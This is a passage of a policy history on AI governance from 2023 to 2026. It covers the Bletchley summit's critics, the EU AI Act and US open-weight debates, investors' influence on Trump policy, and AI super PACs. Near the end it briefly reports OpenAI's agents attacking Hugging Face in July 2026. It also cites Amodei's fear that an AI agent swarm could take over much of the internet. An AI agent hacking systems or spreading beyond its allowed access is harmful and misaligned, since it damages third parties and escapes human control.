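The AI Fringe, a week of talks and discussions, opened on 30 October at the British Library in London. It was separate from the summit but hardly a protest against it. In their report, its editors wrote that it aimed to bring together industry, civil society and academia, and to include communities usually left out of such discussions. Faculty, an AI company that also had a place at the summit, was one of the editorial partners. *AI Safety Summit Diary* (Neff, 2023) describes first-day sessions on AI's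 benefits and risks, on under-represented communities and on research in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The AI and Society Forum, held on 31 October at the Wellcome Collection in London, was closer to an alternative summit. Rachel Coldicutt, who runs a consultancy on technology and society, introduced the forum in *AI Safety is a Social Problem* (Coldicutt, 2023). She argued that AI safety is "primarily, an issue of power and influence", although people often treat it as a technical puzzle. According to the invitation to the *AI and Society Forum*, the organisers divided the free tickets among campaigners, policymakers, academics, funders and businesses so that groups with little presence at the other events could come.

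At an unconference, a meeting where participants shape much of the programme, Connected by Data asked people in one workshop to write their own agenda for the Bletchley Park summit. Freeguard (2023), in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, explains that the organisers started from the idea that a summit is only one stage in a process. Much of the important work happens beforehand, when governments agree on what they will announce, and afterwards, when they have to carry it out. This was also a good reason to involve unions in September, when the government was still setting its objectives.

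Connected by Data also convened the People's Panel on AI, a group of 11 members of the public chosen by lot to reflect the wider population. They attended Fringe events and discussed them with experts. They recommended a global body to govern AI, with seats for citizens and people from poorer countries as well as governments and companies. For Britain, they recommended a central role for citizens in decisions about AI, a continuing national conversation about it, and training to help people through changes at work.

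The panel's 11 members were far too few to measure public opinion, and they had heard the Fringe's speakers but not the private discussions at Bletchley Park. Their recommendations are better evidence that people without technical training can form a considered view within a few days, which weakens the case for leaving the subject to specialists. Public Voices in AI, a later British research project, worked with the panel as an example of meaningful public inclusion.

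### Critics inside the summit

On the first day, 12 of the civil society guests issued their own statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2023). The signatories included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Deborah Raji and Alondra Nelson. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, also signed.

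Their demands were much more specific than the open letter's. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws against harms from AI, and to pass new ones requiring independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use. They asked for legal liability, ways for people who were harmed to get redress, and regulators who could impose penalties. They rejected voluntary measures, writing that companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". The 12 also called themselves "a limited few" who could not speak for everyone affected by AI, particularly those outside richer countries.

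Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute spoke to ministers and executives on 2 November about the concentration of power (AI Now Institute, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, 2023). She said speakers at the summit treated ever larger models as inevitable, but that such models need more chips, cloud computing and data, all of which a few companies control. She named Nvidia for chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft for cloud services. She also warned that dependence on these few companies could endanger the financial system, a concern similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's about monoculture.

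Kak described herself as one of "woefully few civil society voices in the room". She welcomed the idea, just announced by Sunak and the companies, of testing models before release, but called the voluntary agreement fragile. She asked why a company would change a product against its own commercial interest, whether the testers would have enough access and independence, and what would happen when they found a problem. She also asked what the agreement would do about systems already on the market. These questions apply as much to tests for extinction risk as to tests for bias, since a company could ignore the results of either.

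The discussions were broader than the official agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries of eight roundtables from the first day. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who signed the civil society statement, chaired the one on AI's effects on society. Her group called for clearer application of existing law, tests that include social effects, and a wide range of citizens on government advisory boards. Another group warned about the concentration of power already seen on the internet.

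The roundtable on loss of control concluded that current models did not pose an existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. It also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. The British government published the roundtable summaries as the summit's chair and did not adopt them as policy.

### Vice President Harris's speech

Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley Park. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she first called AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons profound threats that demanded global action. She then asked whether the harms people already suffer were not existential for them, giving the examples of an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a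 woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake pictures, and a young father whom the police wrongly imprison after a biased face match. She also called disinformation an existential threat to democracy.

Harris used "existential" in two senses, for harms that can ruin one person's life, such as wrongful imprisonment, and for threats to humanity. Her examples show that present harms are serious enough to need government action, which hardly anyone at the summit denied, but they do not help a government decide how to divide its money between a common harm and an unlikely catastrophe. The wider meaning still helped the critics, because it let them ask for a place on a safety agenda without arguing that extinction was impossible. Kak cited the speech the next day, and Schaake's roundtable used the word in the same way.

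Harris was closer to the civil society guests than to Sunak on regulation. She called the companies' voluntary commitments a first step and asked for legislation, saying that without strong oversight some companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing. She also announced that ten philanthropic foundations had committed $200 million to aims including protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. At Bletchley Park on 2 November, she praised Sunak for bringing together national leaders and technology companies, according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023).

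### The declaration and the critics' demands

The governments' joint declaration covers many of the critics' subjects but accepts few of their remedies.

| What the critics wanted | What the Bletchley Declaration contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of present harms | It names risks in daily life and affirms the "necessity and urgency" of addressing fairness, bias and privacy | Met in words |
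| Protection for workers | It lists employment among the areas where AI is in use, without mentioning workers or unions | Mostly unmet |
| An equal seat for affected communities | It says civil society has a role, and that countries should "endeavour" to involve many partners "as appropriate" | Weak promise |
| A say for countries outside the Global North | It supports help for developing countries to build AI capacity, and a broader group of countries in later talks | Partly met |
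| Compulsory independent testing | It gives frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but imposes no duty | Unmet |
| Liability, redress and penalties | It mentions accountability, but none of these three | Unmet |
| Research free of industry influence | It supports an international research network and more public expertise, with no rule on independence | Mostly unmet |
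| Limits on concentrated power | Nothing | Unmet |

Some of these failures were inevitable, because a short political declaration could not have created legal liability or imposed fines. But the governments could have promised to pass domestic laws on testing. Instead, in the text published by the UK government, they asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and encouraged developers to be open about their plans.

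In the declaration, the governments welcome work in other international bodies on bias, privacy and human rights, but set their own agenda for frontier AI, with shared research, risk-based national policies and further summits. The critics had won recognition of present harms, but nearly all the new commitments concerned frontier models.

The open letter probably had little effect on the wording, since diplomats usually settle such a text well before ministers arrive. Earlier criticism may have had more effect, because people had been objecting to the narrow agenda for weeks. In December, Hawes and Hall (2023) judged in *After the Summit* that the meeting had been more successful than many people had expected, but noted that its organisers had faced difficult questions about its scope and guest list.

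## What open-model advocates won in law

Five weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed on the AI Act, the first law to show the results of the 2023 open-source campaign. Four American decisions followed within two years, and in 2026 the spread of Chinese open-weight models reopened the debate in Washington over how to regulate open models.

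### The EU AI Act

Negotiators had made progress during 2023 on a graduated scheme with stricter duties for more powerful models, but in November Germany, France and Italy turned against it under pressure from their own AI companies. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) warned that this could jeopardise the whole AI Act. According to TechInformed, the three governments wrote in a joint paper that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct, under which developers would write model cards, short documents that describe a model. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no penalties at first, so it is unclear how the codes would have been enforced.

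Much of the pressure in France came from Mistral. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, it opened a Brussels lobbying office that summer under the former minister Cédric O, who played a key role in turning the French government against rules on foundation models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that governments ban malware rather than regulate the programming language C, which people can use to write it. But a trained model, unlike C, might give a criminal knowledge he lacks.

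Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which monitors lobbying, found that 78 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, and thinks that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". The outcome only partly supports that view. The Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers and weakened the duties, but the final Act still puts binding duties, backed by fines, on developers of general-purpose models.

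| Duty in the final Act | Closed model below the threshold | Open model below the threshold | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
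| Test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations carries systemic risk, which roughly means that it could do harm on the scale of the whole EU market. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

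The Act also exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the rules on disclosing AI content. This was a success for small developers. In a joint paper in July 2023, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and four other organisations had accepted documentation duties for every foundation model on the market, and the final Act requires less than that of open models below the threshold.

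Meta gained less from the exemption. The Commission explained in its July 2025 guidelines that a licence does not count as open source if it sets limits based on the number of users, as Llama's does. The computation threshold was also a problem. When the negotiators set it at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, about twelve times what Llama 2 had needed, the exemption seemed to cover every open model. The best open models soon exceeded that limit. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024, nine days before the Act entered into force, took nearly four times the threshold.

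Mistral's conduct weakened its case. MLex reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the company was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules. The two companies announced the partnership in February 2024, along with a new model whose weights Mistral did not release. Politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's independent, open alternative had some reason to feel misled.

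### The Commerce Department's report

In his executive order, President Biden had told the Commerce Department to consult the public on open weights and recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received more than 300 comments and published its report on 30 July 2024. NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Banning releases would also make the missing evidence harder to collect.

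NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks in three steps:

1. Collect evidence about what open and closed models can do, and choose indicators for each risk.
2. Compare the indicators with thresholds set in advance.
3. Act when a threshold is crossed, by restricting weights or by some other measure, such as controls on the physical materials an attacker would need.

The most useful idea in the report is the "policymaking runway", the time between when a closed model first shows an ability and when an open model matches it. Once an open model has the ability, nobody can be sure of withdrawing it, so a restriction works best before the runway ends. NTIA therefore wanted the strongest closed models audited, by compulsion where the law allowed, because those models indicate what open models will soon be able to do. Under this plan, open developers would stay free to publish, while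 closed companies would face more of the scrutiny.

NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Less than six months later, President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the report, so officials had little time to build that capacity. Open-model advocates had won a recommendation against restrictions for now, but they had little assurance that anyone would carry out the rest of it, which called for monitoring the risks and responding to them.

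### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. It required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage.

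Open-source advocates objected to the rules on modified copies. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the new version only after using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spending more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have remained responsible. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less, so before publishing a model, a company like Meta would have had to judge whether a stranger could cheaply make it dangerous.

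Ng, LeCun, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also opposed it, writing in Fortune that it would hold back open-source development and academic research. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Wiener made several concessions, including one that limited a developer's shutdown duty to copies of the model it controlled. No open model then available reached the bill's threshold, so the objection was again about later releases. The objection was still serious, because the law would have held developers responsible for changes others made to their models, which they could neither see nor stop.

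Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He did not mention open source in his veto message. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. This reasoning could harm open developers, because it also supports regulating smaller models. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, an objection that resembles Howard's and Ng's case for regulating uses.

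Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to advise on a replacement. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 100 million dollars | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for companies whose revenue exceeds 500 million dollars a year |
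| Before release | Take reasonable care, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a report on the model and, for large companies, a safety framework |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down the copies the developer controls | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | No duty |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
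| Employees who report dangers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It hardly needs one, because a company that publishes its weights can write a safety framework and report incidents as easily as a closed company can. SB 53 also leaves out the duty in SB 1047 that open developers feared most, which was to prevent harm from other people's versions of their models. Both bills included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers, something LAION and Delangue had asked for in 2023.

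### The Action Plan

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration said that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard for businesses and researchers around the world, and that America needed leading open models "founded on American values". It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but proposed to encourage openness by giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and helping smaller businesses adopt open models.

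The plan gave developers no enforceable rights, and it included instructions for officials to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. But two years after senators discussed licensing GPT-4, the government was encouraging companies to publish their models' weights. OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since 2019.

The timing suggests that China was a factor. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at reasoning. Restricting the weights of American models would no longer have kept such abilities from anyone who could download a Chinese one.

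### Chinese models and the letter of July 2026

American companies began building on the Chinese models. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times.

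In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale" through distillation, and in July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions. Officials were also weighing cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed companies. That step is of doubtful value for weights that are already public. The Chinese developer Zhipu was on the list in 2026, but anyone could still download its newest model.

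On 24 July, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" amid speculation that the administration would restrict open models, as Chow (2026) reported the same day in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*. The signatories argued that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interpreted the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban.

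News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had signed the letter because the list of names kept growing. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* correctly reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing at the launch. OpenAI had signed by 25 July, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Microsoft, one of the first signatories, counted more than 270 companies and organisations on the list by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. EleutherAI, which was absent at first, had also signed by then, but Anthropic had not.

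OpenAI's and Google's signatures on the letter weaken the accusation that every closed laboratory wanted open models banned. But signing required little of them, because the letter did not commit anyone to publish anything.

On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a pre-release testing framework that excluded American open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on American media, cites unnamed sources as saying that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities would go to the government for voluntary tests, and that open models might follow if they made a breakthrough. The letter may have had little to do with the exclusion, because eleven days is a short time to change such a framework and the strongest American models were closed anyway.

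On 1 September a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would have the Commerce Department promote the use of American open models (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The department would also publicise the risks of Chinese open models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

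The strongest case for restrictions came on 20 November, when the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release about five months earlier. In NTIA's terms, that gap was the runway. The developer may have had a commercial interest in the comparison, but the government's standards institute also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. The chairmen added that anyone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

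They also pointed to break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. NTIA lacked this kind of evidence in 2024. The break-ins do not by themselves establish marginal risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reported that they wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies. But the chairmen found that American companies had no domestic open model cheap and capable enough for their needs. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that the chairmen proposed a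 "national American open-weight initiative" with public computing power. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

In November, the administration was considering a milder rule for private companies that would make them disclose on their websites which Chinese models they used. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support. Officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies over their open models.

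China may restrict its own releases first. In October its government proposed export controls on some AI models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten. Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use such models online but might lose access to the weights.

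In the United States, a general licence for publishing weights would raise the constitutional question of whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the answer is unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. At the start of December, Congress was more occupied with chip exports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also describe a business leaders' group's plan for the incoming Democratic majorities. The plan would let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. For an open-weight model, officials would have to use that power before publication.

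### How much the 2023 campaign caused

The campaign had its clearest effect on the drafting of the AI Act. Early versions had no separate provision for open-source AI. In June 2023, after LAION's first letter, the Parliament exempted open-source components but expressly excluded foundation models. Open foundation models got a partial exemption only in the final negotiations, while France, Germany and Italy were resisting rules on foundation models in general. The non-profits probably helped shape the wording, and governments with companies to protect gave it political weight.

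Research seems to have influenced the NTIA report more than lobbying did. NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had developed and that several advocates had urged it to use. It found little evidence of added risk, so it could hardly recommend a ban.

It is harder to credit the campaign with preventing restrictions in the United States. By December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI safety law for open or closed models, so the lack of a law on model weights needs no special explanation. In California, Google and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 alongside open-source developers, and Governor Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing it.

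The model releases may have helped open-model advocates more than the letters did, because every strong model that Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek published made it less useful to restrict the next one of similar ability.

Competition with China best explains the Action Plan and the limits of the advocates' success. In 2023 they had argued that open models are safer because anyone can inspect them, which applies equally to Chinese and American models. If Washington had accepted that argument, it would have had less reason to treat the two differently. The House chairmen instead adopted Delangue's other argument, that open-source AI serves American interests, and proposed public support for American open models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal systems.

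## How the investors' arguments entered US government

Besides open weights, the Trump administration took up other demands from Andreessen's 2023 essays. During 2025 the president and vice president also repeated the investors' warnings about incumbents, censorship and regulation, sometimes in very similar words.

| Investors' claim in 2023 | Official act in 2025 | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| America must dominate AI | Executive Order 14179, 23 January | The policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" |
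| Safety rules protect large incumbents | Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, 11 February | Officials should ask whether a rule is "for the benefit of the incumbent" |
| AI safety leads to censorship | Order on "woke AI", 23 July | Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" |
| Regulation crushes start-ups | Executive Order 14365, 11 December | State laws form a "patchwork" that is harder to obey, "particularly for start-ups" |

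Similar wording does not show that the investors persuaded anybody. Republicans had complained for years about censorship on social media, and Donald Trump applied the complaint to AI early. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he promised at a December 2023 rally in Iowa to cancel President Biden's executive order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

The Republican Party put the first pledge in its 2024 platform, which delegates adopted on 15 July (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). The platform complained that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" (Fortune, 2024). Republicans promised to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump the day after delegates adopted the platform. Andreessen's essays are older than the pledge, but the party seems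 to have already agreed with the two investors on this point when they backed Trump.

### Appointments and the first orders

The investors' influence is easier to see in Trump's appointments. He chose David Sacks, a co-founder of Craft Ventures, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner there, became head of the federal personnel office. Vance had been a venture capitalist, and Andreessen had invested in his fund.

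Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which told officials to review everything the government had done under the old order and to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Trump did not name any existing policy that was holding AI back. He put Sacks and two other officials in charge of writing the AI Action Plan.

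Trump left extinction risk out of the order rather than arguing that it was unreal. He wrote that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Investors had asked for this change of priorities, but any president who mainly wanted economic growth and an advantage over China might have made it anyway.

Vance came closest to the investors' reasoning. He told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask who would benefit. He had made this regulatory capture argument as a senator in July 2024, before he held any power over AI policy. In his case the argument does seem to have shaped his view, though his years as an investor may have made it attractive.

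### The order on "woke AI"

In the July 2025 order, Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles. A model had to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and it could not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. His main example was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. A company that broke these terms could lose its contract and have to pay to replace the model.

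The order takes up Andreessen's complaint but gives federal officials the kind of power he had warned about, because they must judge whether a model is neutral. A company that wants government contracts has a reason to train its models to suit those officials, and selling the same model to everyone may be cheaper.

Trump limited the order to government purchases, where the government can set conditions like any other buyer. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and he let companies meet part of the neutrality rule by disclosing the instructions and tests behind a model. The order does not address tests for dangerous abilities, so Republicans could support it whatever they thought about extinction risk.

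### State laws and Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The investors also wanted Congress to preempt state regulation of AI, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the subject. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large tax and spending bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Republicans controlled both chambers, so the investors had failed to persuade their own allies. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the ban, wanted to keep state protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. Other Republicans objected to taking power away from the states. Almost none of the opposition concerned extinction. The ban failed mainly because it would also have overridden popular laws on present harms.

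Three months later Sacks blamed Anthropic for the states' activity. Replying to an essay in which the company's Jack Clark defended being afraid of AI, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. In May 2025 he had conceded that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that collects his remarks. This position is more moderate than Andreessen's view that the fear is a category error.

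Anthropic had opposed the ten-year ban and supported California's SB 53. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to large companies, so Anthropic was asking for rules that it would have to follow and start-ups would not. Sacks's complaint fits Colorado's 2024 AI Act better, because that law put duties on many businesses that use AI in decisions such as hiring. But legislators passed it to prevent discrimination, and fear of extinction had little influence on it.

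The White House gave Sacks ethics waivers so that he could work on AI policy while he and his firm held technology investments.

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to restrain state AI laws by executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge such laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

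The administration tried twice more in 2026. In March it sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on its theory that some state laws, such as Colorado's, were already invalid where they conflicted with federal rules. By the end of November, neither had become law.

The pressure may still have had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mostly on notices to consumers. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it in 2024, so he may have wanted a weaker law anyway. Also in May, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though a trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had asked him to veto it.

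The industry's case for one national law has substance. States passed 131 AI laws in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and a company that sells nationwide may have to comply with several definitions of the same product. CCIA's economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. That figure deserves little weight, because $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption.

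### Leading the Future

Andreessen and Horowitz were already large political donors when Leading the Future, a network of super PACs devoted to AI, started with their support in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to defeat critics and reward allies in both parties. People worried about AI safety set up a rival network, Public First, a few months after Leading the Future started.

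| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million) and other supporters of AI safety |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
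| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

*AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) reports the spending and results, using Public First's own figure for its spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit connected with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

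The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore shown that it could make a critic's campaign harder, but it had not secured a friendlier nominee.

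The fight also hurt the network. Brockman dropped a second planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of official records.

Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won without help. Its most expensive loss was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million there on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI regulation.

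These defeats do not prove that voters rejected the investors' arguments. Stan reports that it was a very good year for Democrats and that most of the Republicans either AI network backed in close races lost. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the side with cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided, but cryptocurrency accounts for most of that money.

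However, public opinion had clearly turned against AI. In an exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, many of them with data centres, jobs and electricity bills in mind. The industry remained unpopular even though Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the whole election cycle, mostly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

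### The request to slow down

By then some of the industry's leaders were asking for a slower pace. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public warning, and 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

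1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones, and check that they comply.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had "made little sense" because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Opponents of the pause letter had often made a similar point.

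Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take the first step too, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported Amodei. Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed but added that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

Trump refused. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." This was the argument about China, and it does not depend on whether AI is dangerous. China's government was not keen either. Its newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", which extends the charge of regulatory capture from shutting out rival companies to holding back a whole country.

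About two weeks later Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control they agreed to. The companies would monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. It does not name a common auditor or a testing method, and it does not limit the pace of development. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

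The accord's form suits the investors, since nobody needs a licence and nobody can be fined, but its content suits them less. The signatories promised to make sure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a risk that Andreessen left out when he made his comparison with a toaster. They also wrote that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Trump may have changed his mind about the danger, or he may have wanted something to show worried voters five weeks before an election.

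### The objections of 2023 return

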